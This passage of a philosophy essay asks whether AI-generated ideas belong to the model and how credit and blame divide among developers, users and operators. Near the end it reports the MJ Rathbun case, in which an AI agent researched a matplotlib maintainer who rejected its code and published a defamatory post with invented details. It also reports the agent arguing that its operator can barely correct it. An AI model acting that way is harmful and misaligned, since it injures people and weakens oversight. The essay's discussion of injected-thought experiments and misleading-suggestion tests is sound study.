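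When a user types a conjecture into a prompt, the model represents it, but this no more makes the conjecture the model's own than reading a sentence makes it yours. On Stephens and Graham's account, we would have to ask whether the conjecture fits the system's other beliefs and goals, if it has any. We can investigate that from outside, unlike whether a thought ever feels alien to a model, because only something with an inner perspective could have that feeling.

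### Endorsement and reasons

Harry Frankfurt argued in the 1970s that a person's own attitudes are the ones they endorse on reflection. His best-known example, from 1971, is an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When the addict takes the drug, Frankfurt says, a force other than their own will moves them, because they identify with the second desire. He later argued similarly that an obsessive thought that runs through your head against your wishes happens in you, much as a muscle spasm does.

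Gary Watson objected in 1975 that the second desire is only one more desire. If it counts as the addict's own because a third desire endorses it, the series never ends. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt replied that the series stops when the person is satisfied with an attitude, meaning that they have no tendency to change it, whether or not they feel anything in particular.

A system without an inner perspective could be satisfied in this sense. If an agent drops five approaches to a problem, keeps a sixth after checking it, and defends it against objections, it has sorted its own ideas by a standard and settled on one. Current models may not be stable enough to do this. A model that gives up a correct answer as soon as a user expresses doubt was never satisfied with it. One could also object that endorsing an idea involves caring about it, and that caring involves feeling. But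 Frankfurt explained caring mainly by how a person's will is organised over time, so his theory gives this objection little support.

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) examines how we answer questions about our own minds. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally answer by looking at the sky and judging whether it will, rather than by looking into yourself. Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts on her analyst's word that she feels betrayed by someone. She may have excellent evidence that she feels this way, but she relates to the feeling as she would to a medical condition. If we ask why she feels betrayed, she can tell us what the analyst said, but she cannot justify the feeling by saying what the other person did to her.

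For Moran, an attitude is fully yours if it depends on your reasons, and you can answer for it by giving them. This differs from accountability, which also means bearing the consequences of a mistake. Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome applied the idea to thought insertion in 2009, arguing that people disown inserted thoughts partly because they cannot give reasons for them.

A system without experience can also meet much of what Moran requires. OpenAI's model could answer whether Erdős was right by looking for a construction, and its disproof gives reasons. But the attitude must also depend on those reasons. Freedman and Toni's models often misreported which quality had mattered most in a choice. A proof is a better case than a choice between two drugs because anyone can check that its conclusion follows from its steps. But that check doesn't show that the model would have withdrawn the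 conclusion if a step had failed.

A system without an inner perspective could not have a point of view from which the reasons strike it as good. Moran's argument is about the relation between a belief and the reasons for it, and he does not derive that relation from a feeling. Some readers will still think he takes such a point of view for granted, because he writes about the first person throughout.

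### The objection from training

A critic can accept all this and still say that the model's thoughts belong to others, because its standards for endorsing an idea and its sense of what counts as a reason both come from training. On this view, the model is like a ventriloquist's dummy that can answer questions, but whose voice comes from the people who wrote its training data and rated its answers.

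The usual reply is that people are in the same position, since nobody chooses their genes, their first language or the beliefs they absorb before they can question any. Galen Strawson argued in a 1994 paper that to be ultimately responsible for how you are, you would have to have chosen to be that way, according to principles you already had. You would then have to have chosen those principles too, and so on without end. He concluded that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Most of us still think that some of our thoughts are our own. If they are, a thought can be our own even though it comes from causes we did not choose.

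The reply works against the bare claim that training produced the model's ideas, but less well against objections to how training produced them. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagines Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard, and her easygoing colleague Beth. Their dean has Beth secretly brainwashed until she shares Ann's values. On reflection, both women now endorse their devotion to work, so both pass Frankfurt's test, but Mele thinks Beth's devotion is not her own in the way Ann's is.

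Developers do try to instil particular attitudes, and they can test many versions of a model and keep the one that gives the answers they want. No parent has that much control. But Beth had values of her own, which the brainwashers overrode. A network at the start of training has none to override, which makes it more like a child than like Beth. As far as is known, no one at OpenAI trained the model towards number fields of growing degree either. The complaint about control therefore applies much more strongly to an opinion the developers wanted a model to express than to a discovery they did not foresee.

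A larger difference between people and models appears after training. People brought up in a religion or a school of thought can spend years testing it against experience, and may end up rejecting it or holding it for better reasons. John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is your own if you would not have resisted the way you came to have it, had you paid attention to it. A model can reason about its training in this way within a conversation. For example, it might trace its confidence in an answer to raters' preference for confident answers, and lower that confidence. But its weights don't change, so the next conversation starts with the same habit. An agent that keeps notes can carry the correction forward, but only while it has them.

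People also usually know roughly what they have read. A mathematician may forget where a particular trick came from, as Brown and Murphy's experiment suggests, but can normally say whose papers they studied. Training data shapes a model's weights without leaving a comparable record of who contributed what, which is partly why the Leiden Declaration criticizes the use of uncited sources. In autumn 2026, number theorists had a disagreement of this kind about elliptic curves.

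### The elliptic curve records

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A line through two such points meets the curve in a third, so known points yield new ones. The curve's rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to produce all the others. Nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit, and mathematicians have competed for decades to find curves of higher rank.

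Noam Elkies of Harvard made the largest advance in 2006. He found a K3 surface that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, almost all with rank at least 17, and searched them for one with extra points. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), this raised the record rank from 24 to 28, where it stayed for nearly two decades. In 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun searched the same surface and found a curve with 12 points beyond the usual 17, raising the record to 29 (Simons Collaboration, *Record breaking elliptic curve!*, 2024).

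On 20 August 2026, someone using the name "ranksunbounded" submitted a curve of rank at least 30 to the public Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, where it is listed as *curve #273*. Three days later Ava Howell, a cryptographer, submitted *curve #302*, with rank at least 31. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits both curves to Claude with Howell and Levent Alpöge. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Howell and Alpöge used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, and that both knew the field well.

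The complaint came on 15 October, when a pseudonymous account, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted a video by the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo under the words "Credit where it's due, please". Lozano-Robledo called it unfortunate that someone else had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to reveal that they exploited the work of Elkies and of Elkies and Klagsbrun. In the quoted remark he does not say who did this, how they did it, or which examples he means, though he presumably means the two record curves.

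In *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, dated 25 August, Elkies (2026) writes that before that summer every known curve of rank above 24 came, as far as he knew, from his surface. He had checked the two new curves, and they were not among the slices he had used. Alpöge and Howell had not yet revealed their method. His check rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that Claude just searched Elkies's slices further than he had, but the complaint could still hold, because one can sometimes slice a K3 surface into elliptic curves in more than one way, and because the search technique could work on a different surface.

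Claude also probably did not copy the surface from a publication. Elkies had described it in 2006 and 2007 but had never published its equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. He expected others to reconstruct it and was surprised that nobody did until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein emailed him an equation he had found with help from Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok. The first rank-30 curve appeared on the leaderboard the next day, which Elkies calls a coincidence. If Claude used his surface for the records, it had to rebuild the surface from his description or get the equation from somebody.

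Mathematicians who use an old surface to find a new curve, as Elkies and Klagsbrun did in 2024, have plainly found something. Claude, Alpöge and Howell did not borrow the curves themselves, since nobody had published a curve of rank 30 or 31 before. Rubinstein had to do real work to get his equation, but he set out to recover a surface that Elkies had already found and described, and nobody would call that surface Rubinstein's.

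Lozano-Robledo's complaint is mostly about acknowledgement, which is separate from whose thought it was. A student who solves a new problem by her teacher's method and forgets to mention the teacher has been careless, but she has still solved the problem. Lozano-Robledo seems to accept this. In *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, from the same month, Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026) write that Alpöge and Howell first found curves of rank at least 31 "with the help of Claude". They also list a rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun dated 2025, so those two may have had a rank-30 curve before Claude did. theHigherGeometer reported that by 17 October Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

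The thought would be Claude's own in Moran's sense only if Claude had reasons for searching where it did and could give them. One could ask it why that family of curves looked promising, and what it would try after exhausting the family. A student who has made a method her own can answer such questions even if someone else invented it, unlike a student who just follows a recipe. The simple prompt suggests that Alpöge and Howell did not dictate the approach, which would make Claude's training and reasoning its most likely sources. But without knowing the method, outsiders can't tell how far Claude adapted what it had learned. Epoch AI had hoped that an AI would solve the rank-30 problem through "a useful new idea". If Lozano-Robledo is right, the search may have required less novelty than Epoch AI expected.

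Other number theorists have kept better records of where their ideas came from. *7-adic Galois representations of elliptic curves over the rationals via Kummer descent* (2026) has a section on this. The mathematicians themselves started from a paper by Furio and Lombardo and worked on the resulting curves. Claude Opus 5 then pointed out that these curves are equivalent to a well-known one, the Fermat septic, over a larger number system. A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, suggested a cleaner way to state one of their methods. It also noticed that they had misread a result of Furio and Lombardo's and were partly repeating the pair's work. *Elliptic curves with torsion Z/5Z* (2026) says that its construction came from an investigation with Claude, "following ideas of Jaswal".

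These statements rely on people who watched the work and could compare what they gave the model with what it gave back. The statements cannot show where Claude got the observation about the Fermat septic. Costa and Lozano-Robledo protect their own claim by declaring that they had the main ideas of their paper before they started using language models. No model could make the same declaration about its training data, because it produces everything after training.

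### Experiments on models

Researchers have begun to test whether models can tell their own contributions from other people's. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the most direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one experiment, he showed Claude a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and asked which word came to mind. He then wrote Claude's answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually replied that the word was an accident.

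Claude could have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To test this, Lindsey recorded the pattern of the network's internal activity associated with "bread". He then reran the conversation and added this pattern at a point before the answer, as if Claude had already been thinking about bread. Claude became much more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have this effect.

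Lindsey concludes that the model checks its earlier internal activity as part of judging whether it meant to say something. This resembles the comparison Frith proposed for people. Another possible explanation is that the added pattern simply made "bread" seem a more reasonable answer to the question. Either way, the judgement depended on something inside the network that did not appear in the text.

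The experiment also shows that the judgement easily goes wrong, because Claude accepted authorship of a word that Lindsey had typed. People make similar errors. In a 1999 study by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, participants moved a cursor jointly with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced it to stop on a certain picture. Participants were more inclined to say they had meant to stop there if they had heard the picture's name a few seconds earlier.

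In a related test, Lindsey planted a concept in the network and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, which is close to asking about thought insertion. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when it was planted at the most favourable place and strength. The model reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without one. The ability is therefore real but unreliable. It worked best at a different depth in the network from the judgement about "bread", which suggests that the two use different mechanisms.

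Neither result shows whether Claude experiences anything. A factory robot compares its arm's intended position with its actual one, and nobody infers from this that the movement feels like the robot's own. We already believe that Mellor's patient has experiences, so we can learn from her report what one of them is like, but whether Claude has any experience to report is in dispute.

People rarely type words into a model's answers, but they constantly give it ideas. To study what happens when those ideas are bad, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, added a wrong but plausible suggestion to each task in six existing tests, worded as a user's hunch ("I think the issue is in..."). In five of the tests, a language model that had seen the right answer wrote the suggestions, and sometimes it was the model being tested. In the sixth, the suggestions followed rules that human experts wrote.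 The tasks did not change, so any drop in the score came from the suggestions.

Almost every score fell, though Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose slightly on a programming test. The largest relative drop was on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4 to 36.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 67.9 to 61.7 on the same test, but the comparison is not quite fair, because each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while the Claude model received suggestions written by a Gemini model. Warning the models about misleading suggestions only partly helped.

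Wu and colleagues also read the records of the agents' steps to see how agents realised they had been misled and what they attributed the mistake to. An agent that wrote "the user suspected this file, but the error is elsewhere" would have kept the user's idea apart from its own conclusion. An agent that built its whole plan on the user's hunch would have made the idea its own only in the weak sense of acting on it. By Frankfurt's standard, it would have endorsed the hunch if it had checked it and been ready to drop it if it was wrong. Some of the lower scores may also reflect obedience, as when an employee carries out a manager's bad plan without believing in it.

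In one variation relevant to Moran's account, agents in simulated conversations with customers did even worse when the customer demanded a detailed explanation before agreeing to a better solution. Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle to communicate their reasoning. An agent that can't defend a right answer to a stubborn customer meets Moran's condition only partly, though many people with sound opinions would also fail to defend them. The test measures what agents do under pressure from others, and an agent could resist every bad suggestion without having any inner perspective.

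Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, looked inside the network for signs of where an answer came from. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name from memory. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to remember it. If it couldn't, they left the unfamiliar name in the passage, so the model had to read it there. They then trained probes to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal activity as it answered.

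The probes worked well on all three small open models tested, scoring up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Programs that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording of the passages revealed some of the answers but far from all. The probes might have detected familiarity instead of source, because the remembered names were all familiar to the model and the ones it read were all unfamiliar. However, they were also 92 to 99 per cent accurate on two other sets of questions, which makes this less of a worry. When a model drew on the wrong source, its error rate rose by up to 70 per cent.

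These networks therefore contain information about whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. Brink and colleagues, unlike Lindsey, did not alter this information to see what would change, so their probes do not show that a model uses it, could report it or is aware of it.

The probes also sort answers into only two groups, those that came from the model's weights and those that came from the prompt. Running one on the model that found the rank-31 curve would at best show that the method came from the weights and not from Alpöge and Howell's prompt. The dispute is about whether Claude remembered the method from Elkies's papers or worked it out afresh from what it had learned, and a probe would count both as coming from the weights.

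## Whether credit can be separated from responsibility

Even if a probe could show that Claude worked out the search for the rank-31 curve by itself, number theorists would still have to decide whether Claude deserves credit for the curve. Journals normally assign credit and responsibility together, so whoever signs a paper is praised if it is good and has to answer for it if it is wrong. A language model can't bear the consequences of a mistake, so if the two always go together, it can't earn credit either.

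### Levy's argument

Levy thinks that credit and responsibility are already separate in science. He notes that scientists divide their work, so that one person proposes a hypothesis, another refines it, and others analyse the data or help to interpret it. Language models already do some of these jobs, such as when researchers ask a model to raise objections to a planned argument and then answer them. Levy says that a human who did this would earn co-authorship in some fields, at least at many reputable journals.

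COPE excludes AI models from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Levy takes this to mean that an author must be answerable for the paper, that is, able to assert its conclusions and vouch that reliable methods produced them. He accepts that an AI system cannot do this, but argues that many human authors can't either. A statistician on a medical trial may barely understand the hypothesis. A doctor who ran one of the trial's sites may have expertise that nobody else on the team has, and still be unable to judge the rest of the paper.

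Some sciences rely on computer models that have grown over many years in ways no one can now reconstruct, so no one can fully vouch for the results. Levy also cites the philosopher Quill Kukla, who pointed out that a ghostwriter is sometimes as well placed to answer for a paper as its official authors. We still call all these people authors. In *AI Authorship*, a shorter version of the argument, he concludes that it seems arbitrary to demand more of machines, though he would still require every paper to have some human authors for now.

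One could reply that the medical editors ask for less than Levy supposes. Their rule commits each author to making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy. The statistician can do that without being able to answer the question herself. Levy considers this reading too weak, because a research coordinator who had no part in the study could do it at least as well. But accountability is only one of the editors' four conditions for authorship, so it doesn't have to pick out the authors by itself. The editors also require a substantial contribution to the research, which the coordinator lacks.

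Levy offers three ways to change the rules:

- drop accountability and make anyone who contributes substantially to the ideas an author, which might mean that AI systems already qualify;
- require each author to answer for the whole paper, which would exclude AI systems and a great many people, and leave some papers with no author at all;
- require each author to answer only for their own contribution.

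He considers the third option the least disruptive and says it would exclude AI systems, so his conclusion is more modest than his title, "Responsibility is not required for authorship". The examples of large teams show that authors often cannot answer for the whole paper, but the statistician can still explain why she left forty patients out of the analysis. An argument from these examples to AI authorship would also need a reason to reject the third option.

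It isn't obvious that an AI system would fail under the third option, and Levy says little about why it would. Current models can often answer for a lemma if that means giving reasons for it and dealing with objections, but not if it means losing money or a reputation when the lemma is wrong. Levy defines answerability in the first way, but then adds that the people who take responsibility for a paper are also the ones legally liable for it.

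### Whether every author must answer

The mathematician Thomas Bayes died in 1761. His friend Richard Price found an essay on probability among his papers, wrote an introduction and sent it to the Royal Society, which published it in 1763. Bayes gets the credit for the theorem named after him, but only Price was alive to answer questions about the essay.

The computing society ACM, whose policy Silicon Reckoner reproduces, allows authors who die or become incapacitated before publication to stay on the paper if their estate or next of kin agrees. The same policy requires every author to take full responsibility for the content, which a dead author cannot do. Conversely, someone ACM has banned from publishing can appear only in the acknowledgements, even if they contributed enough to be an author.

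A defender of the publishers could say that Bayes was the kind of being who can answer for his work, and that death only took away his opportunity. A language model has never been that kind of being. The distinction is reasonable if the rule is meant to define what an author is. But if the rule is meant to protect readers, Bayes's ability to answer questions while he was alive didn't help readers in 1763. They relied on Price, which suggests that one living person who answers for the work may be enough.

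Some medical journals already work this way. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed replacing authors with a list of contributors, who would each say what they had done, and one or more guarantors, who would vouch for the whole paper. Levy's paper ends with a note naming him as its guarantor. Under this system a journal could list a model as a contributor and a person as the guarantor, and readers would know whom to contact about a mistake.

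A reader of Levy's shorter version worried that if a machine can be a co-author without answering for anything, human co-authors may come to think that they don't have to check the work either. This could easily happen in a team where everyone assumes that someone else has read the proof. Naming a guarantor would make it less likely, because one person would know that checking the work was their job.

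Two authors and their publisher can divide responsibility for a mistake. In February 2026, the technology website Ars Technica retracted an article by Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland because it contained invented quotations. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Edwards, who was ill with a fever, had pasted a source's blog post into ChatGPT and used the resulting paraphrase as the source's exact words. He said that the mistake was his fault and that Orland had played no part in it, and he did not try to blame ChatGPT. The editor-in-chief apologised for the article, and the site fired Edwards. Each writer answered for his own part and the publication answered for the whole, much as in Levy's third option.

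A sole guarantor may be responsible in name only. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, imagines a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank job applicants. She can overrule the system, and her firm can name her as the person who approved each decision. But she has never examined what the system counts as a "high performer", so nobody has exercised judgement about what the firm should be looking for. Walton thinks holding her responsible would come close to scapegoating. A mathematician who takes responsibility for a proof because Lean has accepted it would be in a similar position if she had not checked that the formal statement matched the intended theorem.

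A paper needs at least one person who has done enough checking to deserve the blame if something is wrong, though that person may have had none of the ideas. Not every author needs to be accountable for the whole paper.

### Why blame is easier to earn than credit

On traditional theories, recklessness or negligence can be enough to make you responsible for a bad result you didn't intend, but you deserve credit for a good result only if you put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. Someone who carelessly knocks over a candle, for example, is to blame for the fire. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) applies this difference to people who use language models.

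Suppose a student types one line into ChatGPT and posts the resulting essay without reading it. The student is fully to blame if the essay falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, but deserves hardly any praise if it contains a brilliant argument. This is because blame depends on whether the student took enough care, while credit depends on what the student contributed. Using a model reduces the student's contribution but not the duty to take care. Porsdam Mann and colleagues think that using a model increases this duty, because generated text needs more checking.

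This argument doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs or an inner perspective, so people who disagree about those questions can still accept it. For the same reason, it doesn't settle whether the credit for the brilliant argument in the student's essay belongs to ChatGPT or to nobody.

The asymmetry also covers fewer cases than its name suggests. A user who spends months checking a model's proof and misses an error that no expert would have found is not negligent and deserves little blame. A short prompt can also take skill. Someone who asked for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture because they had good reasons to expect one would deserve some credit, even if the request took ten seconds to type. Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis took much more than a request like this.

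Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend acknowledging a model that meets some of the conditions for authorship, but not listing it as an author. They also followed their own advice about disclosure. They had ChatGPT produce a brainstorming document, used some of its themes in a manuscript they wrote themselves, and submitted the document as an appendix.

### Responsibility gaps and achievement gaps

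In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what was happening and had enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave if someone uses it as the manual says. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. If it then causes harm, neither meets these conditions. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society would have to face it or stop using such machines, and he considered stopping unrealistic.

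The usual objection is that you can be negligent without predicting the particular harm. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is negligent even though they don't know which child it will bite. Similarly, a person who gives an agent a public blog and never reads it knows something could go wrong. The law can also make people pay for damage that was not their fault, as many countries do with dangerous animals or explosives. This compensates the victim but does not make anyone guilty, so it leaves part of Matthias's gap open.

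The responsibility gap has a counterpart for good outcomes, which John Danaher and Sven Nyholm called the achievement gap in a 2021 paper mainly about work. It opens when machines produce something valuable and no human can claim it as an achievement. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect language models to widen this gap, because people may end up supervising systems that do the writing they used to be praised for, while still taking the blame when the systems go wrong.

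Achievement gaps are harder to close. A legislature can make an agent's owner liable for any harm the agent causes, but it can't make it true that the owner found a proof the agent produced. The most it can do is give someone the benefits that usually come with having made something, as the British rule on computer-generated works does.

The term "achievement gap" also refers only to a gap in human achievements, so it can apply to the unit distance proof whether the proof was an achievement of OpenAI's model, as the second view holds, or belongs to no one.

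### A company that accepts responsibility and disclaims credit

When OpenAI published its ten results in the summer of 2026, it took responsibility for their correctness but refused to name human authors. This position seems fairly natural. If the staff contributed little to the arguments, they deserve little credit, but they should still answer for any errors because they chose to publish the arguments.

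The authors are harder to identify, because the answer depends on which of Levy's options is accepted. If accountability is unnecessary, Astra is an author, because it contributed the main ideas. If authors must answer for the whole paper, nobody qualifies, because OpenAI's staff might be able to act as guarantors but did not have the ideas. If authors answer only for what they contributed, the staff could answer for preparing the manuscripts and formalising the proofs, but the mathematical arguments would still have no author, even with a guarantor.

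A commenter on Silicon Reckoner objects to separating credit from responsibility. In scholarly publishing, he says, whoever gets the credit for a paper's good points has always taken the blame for its bad ones. He adds that software can't be held accountable in any meaningful way, because accountability must be able to make a difference to whoever is held accountable. He thinks a company that wants credit for what its systems do well should accept liability for the harm they cause, but he doubts that companies would agree to this.

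By that test OpenAI risked little, because Lean had already checked the ten proofs. Responsibility for correctness also didn't extend to Stephen Miller's complaint about missing credit in the sphere-packing proof. Human authors would have had to answer that complaint themselves.

Matthias might see a responsibility gap here. Nobody at OpenAI may have known that Astra's argument resembled Miller's, and nobody could have predicted which papers it would draw on. But the company could have searched the literature more thoroughly or asked specialists before announcing the results. Failing to do so is ordinary human negligence, and would be even if every idea in the proof were Astra's.

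The achievement gap is real, though narrower than OpenAI's statement implies. No mathematician can claim to have found the ten arguments, but people built Astra and chose the problems, and OpenAI advertised those achievements. The company received considerable credit for the system even though it disclaimed credit for the proofs.

### How people assign credit and blame

Researchers can measure how much credit and blame people think users of AI deserve. The largest study, *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), had 1,802 participants in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Each participant read one version of a story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin has either written the post without AI, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing.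 In half of the versions, the post contains useful information that could help many people, and in the other half it contains disinformation that could harm them. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it).

The table shows how the average ratings changed, in points, when Robin used AI instead of writing the post alone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

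| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Singapore is missing because a programming error showed information about language models to the no-AI group. In Singapore's other two groups, which read about AI, Robin received 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one.

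Using a standard model lowered credit but not blame, which fits the asymmetry. In Britain, using AI increased blame. Participants in every group also gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, but Earp and colleagues warn that the two scales may not be comparable.

The results for the personalised model are more surprising, because Robin did no more work on the post itself than with the standard model. Participants may have been rewarding Robin for the earlier writing, or they may have felt that a post in Robin's style was more Robin's own. If earlier writing can earn credit through a model, then the mathematicians whose papers OpenAI's models learned from might also deserve some credit for the proofs. Earp and colleagues did not ask about the people who wrote the training data, or how much credit the model deserved.

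They collected the answers between July and September 2023. Participants read a description that gave ChatGPT as an example, and no model wrote anything for the study. Most participants had probably never seen an AI system do original research. People might judge someone who uses the agents of 2026 differently, and their judgments about a blog post may not apply to a theorem.

### Signing what one does not feel one wrote

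*The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, published by Fiona Draxler and colleagues in 2024, reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants, in which people produced short personal texts with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Participants generally did not feel that they owned or had written the generated texts, but they did not publicly name the AI as an author either. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt that it was theirs. When told that the ghostwriter was human, participants were more willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter, but the gap between what they felt and what they declared was even larger.

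People were signing other people's words before language models existed. Readers of a politician's ghostwritten memoir may not mind, but the practice makes bylines less informative about who had the ideas. It also means we can't treat a user's signature as evidence that the user considers the work their own.

A more recent experiment gave writers much more control. For *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built an editor that suggests one sentence at a time, only when the writer asks, and shows it in grey until the writer accepts it. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", a persona presented as a writing coach. For half of them, the editor adapted its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing.

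Participants rated how much each text felt like their own on a seven-point scale. The ratings were about 1 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and about 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The work felt about 0.9 points less demanding with AI. Presenting the system as Emma did not prevent the loss of ownership. Adapting the suggestions to the writer's style raised ownership ratings by about 0.43 points, and these writers used about five percentage points more of the AI's text.

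Part of the difference may have come from the tasks. Everyone wrote the email alone and the other two texts with help, so if people generally feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email, that gap would look like an effect of AI. The comparison between adapted and ordinary suggestions is more reliable because both groups did the same tasks. Its result differs from that of Draxler and colleagues, who found that personalising the text did not change the effect.

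The writers who received adapted suggestions felt more ownership, although they had let the AI write more. A text can feel more like yours because it sounds like you, even if you contributed less of it. This is a good reason not to assign credit based on how users feel. Feeling less ownership also doesn't make anyone less accountable, because the person who sends the cover letter has still told an employer that its contents are true.

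### The attack on a software maintainer

In these studies, a person always at least skimmed the text before choosing to publish it. In February 2026, an AI agent published a text that, as far as anyone can tell, no person had read. The text targeted Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes how matplotlib began requiring a human who understood the changes to be involved in any new code, because it had been receiving so many poor contributions written by AI. Under this policy, he closed a code change submitted by an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then researched his programming record and other personal information, and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy and presented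 invented details as facts. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up agents on their own computers. Shambaugh observed that whoever started the agent was responsible for it in theory, but that in practice no one could find out who that was. He asked the person to contact him, anonymously if necessary.

The operator eventually did so without giving a name. In a later post, Shambaugh quotes them as saying they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could help scientific software projects. They had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog often. When it reported comments from maintainers, they usually told it to respond on its own. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. After the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to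 "act more professional", and left it running for six days after the attack appeared. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The agent's personality came from a file called SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or AI intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. The agent was also allowed to rewrite the file. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

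Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it, while pretending to be an agent. His main evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours in, which he thinks was too soon after his decision for a person to have done the research by hand. This shows that software did the work, but the operator could still have told it to. He also points out that the operator's statement and the personality file could both be invented.

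If the agent did act alone, the credit–blame asymmetry fits the case well. The operator would deserve little credit if MJ Rathbun had fixed an important bug, since they gave it hardly any guidance. They deserve a good deal of blame for the attack, because they let an agent with a combative personality publish anything about real people and then ignored it. Matthias's responsibility gap is small here because the operator could have read the agent's drafts, even though they could not have predicted this post.

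### Whether it helps to call the post the agent's own

Saying that the agent wrote something need not excuse its operator. The agent itself argued, in a comment that Shambaugh quotes, that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's prompt. In fact, the operator could rewrite the agent's personality, take away its access to the blog or switch it off at any time, which is more control than any employer has over an employee.

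Companies have tried the same defence. A passenger named Moffatt bought a last-minute ticket because Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed him about a discount. The tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, sees describing agents in human terms as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

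Ferguson's comparison works for an agent that does what its user asked. But according to the operator, nobody asked MJ Rathbun to attack anyone. If we describe the post as the operator's own words, produced with a tool, we accuse the operator of deliberately smearing a stranger, which they may not have done. Calling the post the agent's own more accurately identifies what the operator did wrong, which was to leave the agent unsupervised.

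Crediting an AI with an idea need not excuse the people who deploy it. When a delivery driver injures someone by driving carelessly at work, the driving is the driver's own, but in many legal systems the employer still has to pay. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, wants the law to likewise treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He warns that if companies could blame the AI, they would have a reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with systems that absolve them of every mistake.

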